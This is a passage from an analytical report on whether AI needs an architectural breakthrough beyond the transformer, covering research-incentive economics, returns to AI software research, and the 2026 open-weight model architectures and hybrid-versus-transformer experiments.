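*Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2021) found a more hopeful result in the same program. Medicare Part D also brought extra money to companies that already sold drugs to elderly people, and those that gained more developed more drugs with chemical structures unlike those of earlier drugs. These novel drugs were less likely to win approval but rested on more valuable patents. The paper concludes that even large companies may avoid risky research that would be worth doing. A review by Craig Garthwaite, quoted in Healthcare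 Economist's *Impact of financial incentives on the value of the marginal drug* (2025), attributes the increase in novel drugs to the cash itself rather than to the profits that the companies expected from them.

The two sets of results are compatible, because the prospect of higher sales attracted companies to safe projects, while money they already had allowed them to take risks. The effect of existing money is probably the best support that the drug studies offer to people who expect an AI breakthrough, since AI developers have raised a great deal of money as well as having a large potential reward. But a company that has committed all its money to the next training run can't spend it on risky projects, as a drug company can with an unexpected windfall.

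What a reward pays for also affects what inventors improve. Before 1990, American rules required most new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulfur dioxide from their smoke. A plant gained nothing by removing more, so inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at cleaning. The Clean Air Act of 1990 introduced tradable pollution permits, which made extra cleaning valuable. Popp found that inventors patented less under the new rules, but that their work now raised the scrubbers' removal efficiency by 1.71% a year.

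AI developers earn money from models that are more capable or cheaper to run, regardless of how they were improved. If better data can produce such models at lower risk than a new architecture, the reward for a better model will mostly lead developers to invest in better data.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Even when companies do respond to a larger reward, discoveries may become harder to make at the same time. The theory in Acemoglu and Linn shows how the two effects combine. Let π be the yearly profit from owning the best drug for a disease, n the number of discoveries per year, i the interest rate and δ the number of discoveries per dollar of research. The owner keeps the profit only until someone finds a better drug, so owning the best one is worth

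V = π/(i + n).

Companies add research until another dollar of it brings in exactly a dollar of expected value, which means that δV = 1. Putting the two equations together gives

n = δπ − i.

Suppose a discovery takes $1 billion of research on average, the best drug earns $150 million a year and the interest rate is 5%. Then n is 0.15 − 0.05, or one discovery every ten years. If the profit doubles, n rises to 0.25, or one every four years. But if each discovery also becomes twice as expensive, n goes back to one every ten years, even though companies now spend $200 million a year on research instead of $100 million. An industry can therefore have growing rewards and growing research budgets without making discoveries any faster. (The theory also assumes that every discovery improves quality by the same factor, so it can't tell us whether a larger reward brings larger advances.)

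Energy research may also have become less productive. Energy prices kept rising until 1981, but patenting in most of the technologies that Popp studied peaked in the late 1970s. He argues that if research had stayed equally productive, patenting should have stayed high until prices fell. He also found that later inventors were less likely to cite the newer energy patents, which suggests that the newer patents were less useful to build on. He adds that this decline applies to a single field, and that researchers can move to a more promising one. In AI, people who run out of ideas for architectures can work on data or training methods instead.

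Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for the same decline across several industries. They treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of their research. So if growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. In their best-known example, computer chips, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the fall in research productivity at 6.8% a year. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reviews this work alongside evidence from other papers and describes the rising effort needed for improvement as a striking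 fact across varied fields.

Bloom and colleagues' "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures percentage growth rather than counting ideas, so its figures can't show whether great inventions have become rarer.

### From falling productivity to research returns

The 18-fold fall in productivity is weaker support than it sounds for the view that AI's easy improvements have gone, because the same figures imply that chip research had very high returns. Returns here are measured by r, where doubling cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. The number of researchers grew by about 6.8% a year, so it doubled about every ten years. If it had been growing at that rate for long enough, cumulative effort doubled every ten years too. Chip density doubled five times in those ten years, so one doubling of effort multiplied density by about 2^5, or 32, which makes r about 5.

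The two measures are compatible because they track different quantities. If efficiency is proportional to K^r, where K is all the research done so far, and researchers add R in a year, efficiency grows at the rate r × R/K. Bloom and colleagues measure productivity as this growth rate divided by R, or r/K. Since K can only increase, this productivity falls as long as r stays the same, however high r is.

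The table shows what different values of r would mean if cumulative effort grew by 20% a year, with the value for chips added for comparison.

| r | Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in effort needed for a tenfold gain | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 100-fold | 25 years |
| 1 | 20% | 10-fold | 13 years |
| 2 | 44% | 3.2-fold | 6 years |
| 5 (chips) | 149% | 1.6-fold | 2.5 years |

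In every row, each further 1% improvement is harder to find than the last, but efficiency keeps growing as long as effort does. Anyone who argues that AI's easy improvements have gone therefore needs evidence that r is low or that effort will stop growing, not just evidence that progress takes more researchers than it used to.

### Estimates for AI software

Published estimates of r for AI software are very uncertain and, according to Epoch AI, fall on both sides of 1. Some forecasters expect that if r is above 1, AI research will speed itself up once AI systems can do it.

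If efficiency and cumulative research effort both grow steadily, r is the logarithm of efficiency's yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of cumulative effort's. Researchers are unsure of both growth rates. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, so that efficiency triples. Then r is 2.7 if cumulative effort grows by 50% a year, but only 1 if it also triples. The estimate of r depends partly on what counts as effort. Epoch AI explains that some models count only researchers' work, while others also include the compute they use for experiments. If that compute has grown faster than the number of researchers, including it lowers r.

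The growth rate of efficiency is also hard to determine. The usual estimates of r assume that efficiency triples each year, a figure from Ho and colleagues that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider too low. A contributor to Epoch AI's newsletter personally guesses that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, and expects this change to raise r several-fold. The increase is smaller under the formula, where going from threefold to tenfold slightly more than doubles r if growth in effort stays the same.

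However, the Epoch AI contributor also thinks existing estimates may be far too high, because they include gains that may have come from using scale-dependent improvements with more training compute rather than from research. Suppose efficiency grows tenfold in a year, but a factor of 3 comes from using old improvements at larger scale. Research then accounts for only a factor of 3.3, and r falls almost back to its original value. The two corrections nearly cancel in this example, but nobody knows the real size of either.

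Even an exact value of r for software would not isolate the returns to research on architecture, because it would also include gains from better data.

### Where the money goes

How much AI companies spend is a poor guide to how hard they are looking for new architectures. The figure usually quoted for AI investment is total capital spending, which pays for data centers and chips. A company can use those chips to serve customers, train models for release or run experiments. Only some of the experiments involve architecture, and many of those test small changes to the transformer.

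Suppose a company raises its yearly spending from $10 billion to $40 billion, mostly to serve many more customers, and its spending on new architectures from $100 million to $120 million. Its total spending has quadrupled, but its spending on the search for a breakthrough has grown by only a fifth.

A good deal of the money also goes to data. Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on it, including on reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practices during post-training. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue. The reward for better models encourages this spending, which may well improve them, but it doesn't fund a search for a new architecture.

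New designs also compete with products for chips, because small experiments can be misleading. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, is quoted by Epoch AI as saying that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." To find out whether a new architecture is one of these, a developer has to test it in a large run, using chips that could otherwise serve customers or train the next transformer. As AI becomes more profitable, the developer can afford more of these tests, but each one also costs more in lost business. The budgets of companies founded to pursue other designs would be a better measure of the search than total capital spending, though they too would measure effort rather than how close anyone is to succeeding.

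## What has changed in the design of language models since 2017

Developers have replaced nearly every part of the 2017 transformer but kept its overall structure. Most of the new parts make models cheaper to run on long texts or easier to train at large scale. Anyone can check this for open-weight models, whose developers release the weights publicly and usually publish a technical report on the design. The table compares the original transformer with GPT-2, DeepSeek-V3 and three leading open-weight models of 2026. The 2026 models are DeepSeek-V4-Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), MiMo-V2.6-Pro from Xiaomi (*MiMo-V2.6*, 2026) and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI (*Kimi K3*, 2026).

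| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Layers | Attention | Feed-forward layer | Residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base model (2017) | 65 million (all) | 6 + 6 | 8 heads | One network | Simple addition |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion (all) | 48 | 25 heads | One network | Simple addition |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion (37 billion) | 61 | Latent | 8 of 256 experts | Simple addition |
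| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 61 | Compressed, and sparse in about half the layers | 6 of 384 experts | Four mixed streams |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (2026) | 1.02 trillion (42 billion) | 70 | Sliding-window in 60 layers, global in 10 | 8 of 384 experts | Simple addition |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 93 | Linear in 69 layers, latent in 24 | 16 of 896 experts | Attention over earlier layers |

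### Attention and the cost of long texts

Attention has changed more than any other part, mainly because of memory. When a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new one. This store, the key-value cache, is small for a paragraph and enormous for a book. Take a model with 80 layers and 64 heads, in which each key and each value is a list of 128 numbers and each number takes 2 bytes. Every token adds

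2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 2.6 MB,

where the first 2 counts keys and values separately. A text of 100,000 tokens then needs 262 GB. An NVIDIA H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, has 80 GB of memory, so one user's conversation would fill more than three of them before the weights took up any space. The chips also have to read the whole cache for every token they generate, which makes long answers slow.

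Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by having several heads share one set of keys and values, while each head keeps its own queries. With 8 shared sets instead of 64, the cache for the same text takes about 33 GB. In MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 128 query heads share 8 sets.

Latent attention goes further by storing, for each token in each layer, one short list of numbers from which learned matrices can rebuild every head's keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 stores 512 numbers this way, plus 64 that carry the token's position. In the 80-layer example, that comes to 9.2 GB. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the same reason for choosing latent attention in a 688-billion-parameter model developed for the Korean government's AI program.

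Another way to save memory is to use sliding-window layers, in which each token can attend only to the most recent tokens. The window is 128 tokens in Xiaomi's models, and the layer's cache stops growing once it is full. With 2-byte numbers, the cache for a million tokens would take about 358 GB if all 70 layers of MiMo-V2.6-Pro were global, but it takes about 51 GB with only 10 global layers. The drawback is that only those 10 layers can retrieve information directly from far back in the text. Xiaomi seems comfortable with that, since *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes five sliding-window layers for each global one, and the newer Pro model has six.

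DeepSeek-V4-Pro combines compression with selection. In about half of its layers, a learned weighted average merges the stored numbers of every four tokens into one entry, with some overlap between neighboring groups. A small scoring network, the indexer, then compares the current token with every entry, and attention uses only the 1,024 highest-scoring entries. A million-token text has 250,000 entries, so attention reads about 0.4% of them. The other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry, which leaves roughly 7,800 entries for the same text, and attention reads them all. Both kinds of layer also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

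DeepSeek calculates that at a million tokens this cache is about 2% of the size it would be with 8 shared sets of 128-number keys and values. For a 61-layer model, that means about 5 GB instead of 250 GB. Producing one token also takes 27% as many operations as in the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Each comparison now takes far less computation, but the indexer still scores all 250,000 entries for each new token, so the total work still grows with the square of the text's length.

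None of these savings makes a model better at predicting the next token. Heads that share keys are less flexible, so if anything the loss rises slightly. The cache also matters little in most of pretraining, when the model processes whole passages at once and the passages are fairly short (DeepSeek started training V4 on sequences of 4,000 tokens). Measured by validation loss, the compute-equivalent gain of grouped-query attention is therefore about 1, even though a model that needs 262 GB of memory for one conversation is hardly usable for long work.

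In post-training, by contrast, the model has to generate long attempts at a task before it can learn from them. Each step of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning used about 25,000 attempts of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each, and generating them accounted for 43.8% of the cost for the Pro model. More efficient attention also reduces the compute needed for this training. An estimate of progress based only on pretraining loss would not include this benefit.

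Developers have also fixed a quirk of softmax. Because a head's weights must sum to 1, they can't all be small even when no token is relevant, and much of the weight often goes to the first token in the text. A gate fixes this by scaling down the head's output when it isn't useful. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a comparison in which a gate reduced the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Kimi K3 and A.X K2 have such gates. DeepSeek-V4 instead adds a learned term to the softmax's denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than 1.

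### Positions and normalization

The 2017 transformer marked each token's position by adding a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to its embedding. GPT-2 instead added a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions and had none for positions beyond that. DeepSeek-V3, like most models of its time, uses rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the difference between their angles, so attention reflects the distance between the two tokens rather than their absolute positions. This makes it easier to extend a trained model to longer texts, though developers usually have to adjust the angles and train a little more.

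DeepSeek-V4 rotates only the last 64 of the 512 numbers in each query and entry. Kimi K3 has no position codes at all. Its linear layers process tokens in order, which presumably gives the model enough information about word order, and Moonshot has no position codes to adjust when it extends the text length. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka writes that it is the first frontier-level model he knows of without position codes in any layer.

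Normalization rescales a token's numbers so that they don't explode or vanish as they pass through dozens of layers. Vaswani and colleagues applied it after each residual addition. GPT-2's developers moved it to the start of each step, which leaves the residual path untouched and makes deep networks easier to train. DeepSeek-V3 uses a version that needs less computation because it divides the numbers by their root mean square without first subtracting their average. DeepSeek-V4 also normalizes the queries and the stored entries before taking their dot products, to keep attention scores from growing too large. Such changes may add little to a model's final performance, but they can determine whether a very large training run finishes.

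### Feed-forward layers and mixture of experts

In a mixture of experts, a layer has many small feed-forward networks instead of one large one, and each token passes through only a few of them. A router multiplies the token's numbers by a learned matrix to give every expert a score. The token goes to the experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sends each token to 6 of 384 experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896, plus two shared experts, according to SGLang, a project that makes software for running language models.

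The model can then have far more parameters than it uses at any moment. In the rule C ≈ 6ND, N becomes the number of parameters that each token uses. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for its 49 billion active parameters. If every token had used all 1.6 trillion, the same text would have cost 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 33 times as much. A model that used all its parameters would generally predict better than a mixture of the same total size, so 33 is not the compute-equivalent gain. But the extra parameters do lower the loss at a given training cost, and in this respect a mixture of experts differs from the memory savings in attention. (It doesn't save memory, since the chips have to hold all the experts.)

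If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. DeepSeek counters this by slightly raising the scores of underused experts during training. It also traced sudden jumps in V4's training loss to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. Choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the weights stopped the jumps, but DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why. Xiaomi froze its router during reinforcement learning to keep the training stable.

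The networks inside the experts have changed too. The 2017 design replaced negative numbers with zero, and GPT-2 used a smoother curve instead. The DeepSeek models use a gated layer, in which one set of computed numbers scales another. V4 also caps these numbers at 10 to suppress extreme values.

Mixture of experts is the most visible difference between GPT-2 and the models of 2026, but it is older than the transformer. Google researchers placed thousands of experts between LSTM layers in early 2017, months before *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer. Large developers took years to make mixture of experts standard, which is some evidence that a useful design can exist for a long time before anyone builds a leading model with it.

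### Residual connections

The residual connection hardly changed for eight years, then in 2026 two leading developers replaced it in different ways. The original version simply adds each new output to a token's list of numbers. By the sixtieth layer, the list is the sum of more than a hundred outputs, and a later layer can't easily recover what any one earlier layer contributed.

DeepSeek-V4 keeps four such lists, or streams, side by side. Call them X, a matrix with one row for each stream. At each step the model computes

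X_new = BX + C·F(AX).

A combines the four streams into one input, F is the attention or feed-forward step, C distributes the output back over the streams, and B mixes the streams with each other. The model recomputes the matrices A, B and C for every token. Earlier researchers had put no restriction on B, and DeepSeek found that training often became unstable. This could happen if B enlarged the numbers even slightly, since a 10% increase in each of 61 layers would make them about 335 times as big. DeepSeek therefore requires that B have no negative entries and that each row and column sum to 1, so that it can redistribute the numbers among the streams but not amplify them.

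The extra arithmetic is small, but moving four streams in and out of memory takes time. DeepSeek rearranged the calculation in its next model, and the formulas in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) imply that this cuts memory traffic from 14 units to 10 with four streams.

Kimi K3 uses what Moonshot calls Attention Residuals. A layer attends over the outputs of earlier layers and selects which ones to use, much as a token attends over earlier tokens. This replaces the transformer's standard residual connections, which didn't involve attention. Moonshot also removed ordinary attention from most of the layers where Vaswani and colleagues had put it.

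### Hybrids that bring back recurrence

Three-quarters of Kimi K3's layers use linear attention, which, like an LSTM, stores a fixed-size summary of the text instead of every token's keys and values. Each head's summary is a table of numbers in which keys serve as addresses.

The simplest version adds each new value at the address given by its key. Suppose a document gives a price as 5 and later corrects it to 8, with the same key both times. The table then holds 13, which is useless. Newer versions follow the delta rule: they first look up what the table holds at that address, then write only the difference between that and the new value. Here the difference is 3, so the table holds 8. For a table S, key k and value v, the update in Kimi Delta Attention is

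S_new = SD + β(v − SDk)kᵀ.

The number β sets how strongly the layer writes. With β at one half and no decay, the price would move only from 5 to 6.5. D makes old contents fade, and the model chooses β and D for each token. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that the older Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba uses in its Qwen models, fades a head's whole table at one rate. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention has a separate rate for each entry of the key, so it can keep some information while discarding the rest. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the developers tried both and chose Kimi Delta Attention after it lowered the loss by about 0.02 in their models of 5 to 15 billion parameters.

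Unlike LSTMs, these layers can train in parallel. An LSTM puts its hidden state through a nonlinear function at every token, whereas the update above only multiplies the old table and adds to it. Two such updates in a row combine into one larger update of the same form, so a chip can compute the effects of several stretches of text at the same time and then combine them.

The memory savings are large. Suppose that in the 80-layer example, 60 layers use linear attention and each of their 64 heads has a table of 128 by 128 numbers. The tables take about 126 MB, however long the text is. If the other 20 layers use latent attention, their cache takes 2.3 GB for 100,000 tokens. The whole model then needs about 2.4 GB, less than a hundredth of the original 262 GB.

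But a fixed-size table can't hold an unlimited amount of text. If each key consists of 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be independent of each other, and beyond that the stored values start to interfere. A model that has to repeat an account number from page 3 of a long contract may retrieve it inaccurately. Developers therefore keep some layers that can look up individual tokens, and they have settled on very similar proportions of these layers.

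*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists the attention designs of eleven high-performing open-weight models as of September 22, 2026. Five of them have recurrent layers: Kimi K3, three Qwen models and GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The table adds the AliceAI model and K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, according to Raschka.

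| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention in the other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 69 of 93 | Latent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 of 93 | Sparse |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 of 45 | Sparse |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and Qwen3.8-27B | 3 in 4 | Grouped-query |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 3 in 4 | Sparse |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | 3 in 4 | Full |

The other six have no recurrent layers. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, two DeepSeek models, MiniMax-M3 and the full-size GLM-5.3 make attention more efficient in other ways, while K2-Horizon still uses grouped-query attention over the whole text in every layer. All eleven models can still look up tokens directly in some way, so none has returned to pure recurrence.

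Tan and colleagues also classified the open designs of 58 releases since 2022. None of the 6 from 2022–2023 was a hybrid, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024–2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026. The trend is probably real, but the counts overstate the return of recurrence, because the survey also classifies a mixture of local and global attention as a hybrid. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has such a mixture, and GPT-3 already alternated full and local attention in 2020. Tan and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, chose the releases by judgment and don't claim that the list is complete. They also warn that the survey can't show whether any form of attention makes a model better, since the models also differ in size, data and training.

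### Refinement or gradual replacement

The developers' own descriptions mostly suggest that newer models refine the transformer. DeepSeek writes that V4 retains the transformer architecture, and Xiaomi calls its backbone "a standard Transformer". Every model in the first table alternates a step that moves information between tokens with a step that processes each token separately. The new parts do the same jobs as the old ones, and even Kimi K3 still does a fixed amount of work per token, which porby saw as a limitation.

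The movement has not all been in one direction. Tan and colleagues report that the Chinese developer MiniMax released hybrids with linear attention, went back to full attention in every layer, and then adopted sparse attention. A company with experience of recurrent layers would be unlikely to give them up if they were plainly superior.

However, an architecture can also disappear one part at a time. Kimi K3 differs from the original transformer in its residual connections, feed-forward layers and position codes, and in the attention in 74% of its layers. In K3.1 Pro, the remaining layers no longer attend to every earlier token either. If developers went from one attention layer in four to one in ten and then to none, the transformer would be gone without any single release having clearly replaced it. Gradual change also avoids much of the risk of switching all at once, because developers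 can test one new part at a time and keep the rest. Kimi K3 could already be counted as the transformer's successor.

Under this report's definition of a breakthrough, the size of the gain matters more than the label. Moonshot claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, released a year earlier, and credits improved data and training as well as the new architecture. Even if accurate, that is slightly less than the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for the field as a whole. If one of K3's many new parts were a breakthrough, we might expect the model to have beaten that rate.

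DeepSeek's results are just as hard to attribute. In the company's internal tests, the base version of V4-Flash beat the base version of V3.2 on most benchmarks, though it uses 13 billion parameters per token and V3.2 uses 37 billion. By the 6ND rule, pretraining V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, against 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, from which V3.2 descends. So the newer model did better with about a quarter less compute. But DeepSeek also changed the attention, the residual connections, the optimizer and the data all at once, and it credits the improvement to the architecture, data and training together.

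These reports weaken the sceptics' argument without providing the evidence the optimists need. Researchers have found many improvements to the 2017 design, and companies adopted them within a few years, so saying that leading models still use that design is misleading if it implies that researchers stopped finding improvements. But most of the improvements solved problems of cost and stability rather than enabling models to learn much more from the same compute.

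The strongest models may have a different architecture. Moonshot concedes that K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a layer-by-layer description of its model. Google described its Gemini 2.5 models as mixture-of-experts transformers, and the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025 combined experts with alternating local and global attention. These are only hints, because both companies may use something different now. A company that had found a much better architecture would have commercial reasons to keep it secret, so the lack of a published successor to the transformer is weaker evidence about closed models than about open ones.

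## Tests of replacements for the transformer and obstacles to adopting one

In the largest published tests, models that combine attention with recurrent layers match transformers with roughly a third to a half less training compute. Designs without attention can also predict text well but are poor at recalling exact passages. To show that an architecture is better, researchers have to train it and a transformer on the same data with the same compute, because released models differ in too many other ways.

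### Hybrids against transformers

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, trained a hybrid with about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP to compare it with Olmo 3 7B, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI that was trained with the same amount of compute. For the hybrid, they replaced three-quarters of the transformer's attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer that Alibaba uses in its Qwen models. Both models have about 7 billion parameters and were trained on 5.5 to 6 trillion tokens.

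The hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens to match the transformer's loss on web text, and 49% fewer to match its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Since the two models use about the same compute per token, those are compute-equivalent gains of 1/0.65 ≈ 1.5 and 1/0.51 ≈ 2.0. Ho and colleagues estimated that the whole field improves threefold each year, and at that rate gains of this size take about five to seven months.

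After pretraining, the hybrid led in math (27.0 against 23.3) and on multiple-choice questions, but trailed in code (17.1 against 19.6) and general question answering. After a further stage of training on selected data, it led in all five areas that Merrill and colleagues measured, though by less than a point in code. This later comparison is less clean because the hybrid's training in this stage followed the recipe of a larger Olmo 3 model, with more data filtering and two runs merged into one.

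The recurrent layers replaced only Olmo 3's sliding-window layers, which make up three-quarters of its attention layers. Both models therefore have the same share of full-attention layers, which can draw on the whole text. The test shows that recurrence works better than sliding-window attention alongside those layers, but not that it works better than full attention.

In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared their hybrid with a stronger baseline, a model with latent attention in every layer. The hybrid has three Kimi Delta Attention layers for each latent attention layer and uses 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters per token. They report that it outperformed the baseline by a sizeable margin on every task they evaluated, with an identical training recipe. According to the README for *Kimi Linear*, the matched runs used 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10^22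 FLOP, a tenth of the compute in the Olmo test. Zhang and colleagues work for Moonshot, which developed the design, so they had an interest in the result. But Moonshot then used the same kind of layer in Kimi K3, a far more expensive model, which it probably would not have done if it doubted its own test.

### Designs without attention

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) tested the xLSTM, a purely recurrent, modern version of the LSTM that can process tokens in parallel during training. The study covered 672 models, 380 of them xLSTMs and the rest transformers built like Meta's Llama 2. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters and were trained on between 2 billion and 2 trillion tokens. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget, over a range of almost five orders of magnitude.

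The xLSTM did better because it needs less compute per token, so the same compute budget can train a larger model. For any given budget, the best xLSTM was larger than the best transformer and trained on about as many tokens. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against size, the best models of both kinds fell close to a single line, so an xLSTM learns about as much as a transformer of the same size. It needs less compute because it avoids attention, whose compute grows with the square of the passage length. The difference was considerable here because they trained on passages of 8,192 tokens, and it would presumably shrink on shorter passages or against a transformer with sliding windows. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, an xLSTM also produced its first new token in 30–50% less time than a transformer of the same size. But Beck and colleagues judged the quality of the models by loss alone,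 without testing them on practical tasks or on recall from long texts. Several of the researchers also work at NXAI, which develops the xLSTM.

Nobody seems to have taken a pure design much further. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that models based on Mamba, Hyena and RWKV, three well-known replacements for attention, have stayed below 15 billion parameters, and that their ability to handle long texts either is limited or has been shown only on artificial tasks.

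Diffusion language models, another kind of rival, begin with a text of blanks and fill in many tokens at once over repeated passes, instead of writing from left to right. Most of them still use a transformer as the network, so their success would change how language models are trained and how they generate text without replacing the architecture.

### Recall of exact text

A model can have a low loss and still be bad at recall, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on repeating something exactly. Merrill and colleagues tested recall in isolation with a small artificial task in which the model reads a list of bits and then gives the value at one position. The transformer was almost perfect and the hybrid was perfect. A purely recurrent model got 83% right with 64 bits and 68% with 128, while guessing would get about 50%.

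Larger models show the same weakness. The table gives scores on RULER, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. Falcon Mamba is a purely recurrent model with about as many parameters and training tokens as the Olmo models, but its training data were different.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
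| Olmo Hybrid 7B, same method for long texts | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B, position codes removed | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | 68.2 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Falcon Mamba may fail on the longest texts partly because of how its developers trained it, but it is already far behind at 4,000 tokens. The hybrid loses to the transformer only at the shortest length. Merrill and colleagues highlight a gain of 14 points for the hybrid at 64,000 tokens. The gain is only 6 points when both models use the same method to extend their range. The other 8 points appear when the hybrid drops its position codes, and they report no result for a transformer with the same change.

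Hybrids may also be able to do things that neither transformers nor recurrent models can. In another artificial task, the model follows a series of updates to a set of pointers and then uses them to look up a bit. Transformers fail to track the updates and recurrent models fail to retain the bits, but the hybrid stayed essentially perfect at every difficulty. Merrill and colleagues suggest that such abilities explain why hybrids learn faster from ordinary text, but their own experiments give some reason for doubt. The skill depends on letting an update reverse the sign of what a layer has stored. Hybrids without that option failed the hardest version of the task but predicted ordinary text just as well as hybrids with it.

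MiniMax got worse results when it replaced some of the full attention in its 230-billion-parameter model, M2, with sliding windows (*The MiniMax-M2 Series*, 2026). The windowed versions scored about the same on MMLU and on retrieval from 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the score for finding the most common words in a text fell from 90 to 72. After fine-tuning, the windowed model was better on some short tasks but clearly worse on most long ones. On simulated help desks, its score fell from 32.5 to 21.0 for telecom but rose from 62.3 to 67.5 for retail.

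However, MiniMax was testing conversion. It first trained the model with full attention, then changed the layers and trained it for hundreds of billions to trillions more tokens. Sun explains in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the attention heads that look up earlier text form early in pretraining, and that later training can hardly change them. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has sliding windows in most of its layers, so the design can evidently work in a strong model.

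### Whether the advantage grows with scale

A gain of 1.5 or 2 would matter much more if it kept growing with the compute budget. Merrill and colleagues trained several designs at seven sizes and measured their average error across math, code and question answering, in bits per byte of text. The table shows four of the sizes.

| Design | 60 million parameters | 370 million | 760 million | 1 billion |
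|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 1.080 | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 1.077 | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Mamba-2 only | 1.146 | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 1.130 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid's lead over the transformer shrinks from 6.8% to 1.9%. The Mamba-2 hybrid beats the transformer at every size up to 760 million parameters but loses at 1 billion, so a researcher who stopped at 760 million would have recommended it. However, all four rivals did worse against the transformer at 1 billion than at 760 million, so the transformer's largest run may simply have gone well. The sizes are also nominal, and the "760 million" hybrid actually has 948 million parameters.

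The scaling laws that Merrill and colleagues fitted to validation loss point the other way. They project that a hybrid with 1 billion parameters needs 1.3 times fewer tokens than a transformer, one with 7 billion needs 1.7 times fewer, and one with 70 billion needs 1.9 times fewer. This growth rests on small differences between the fitted exponents, which they themselves call statistically indistinguishable. When they gave every design the same exponents, 0.22, the only clear difference was in B, the constant in the data penalty B/D^β. It was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. If everything else is equal, the two penalties match when

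D_transformer / D_hybrid = (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8,

and this ratio is the same at every scale. At 10^22 FLOP, the projected difference in loss is 0.042 in the hybrid's favor, with a 95% interval that includes zero. A steady gain of somewhere between 1.5 and 2 fits all of this about as well as a growing one does.

MiniMax's earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, and appeared to match full attention on the benchmarks of the day. At a larger scale, the company found clear deficits in multi-step reasoning, though it gives no scores. It then devised new tests for the weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed, but Sun says nobody knew whether those tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model. The failure may not carry over to newer hybrids, because Lightning Attention lets the old contents of its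 memory fade at a fixed rate and doesn't use the delta rule.

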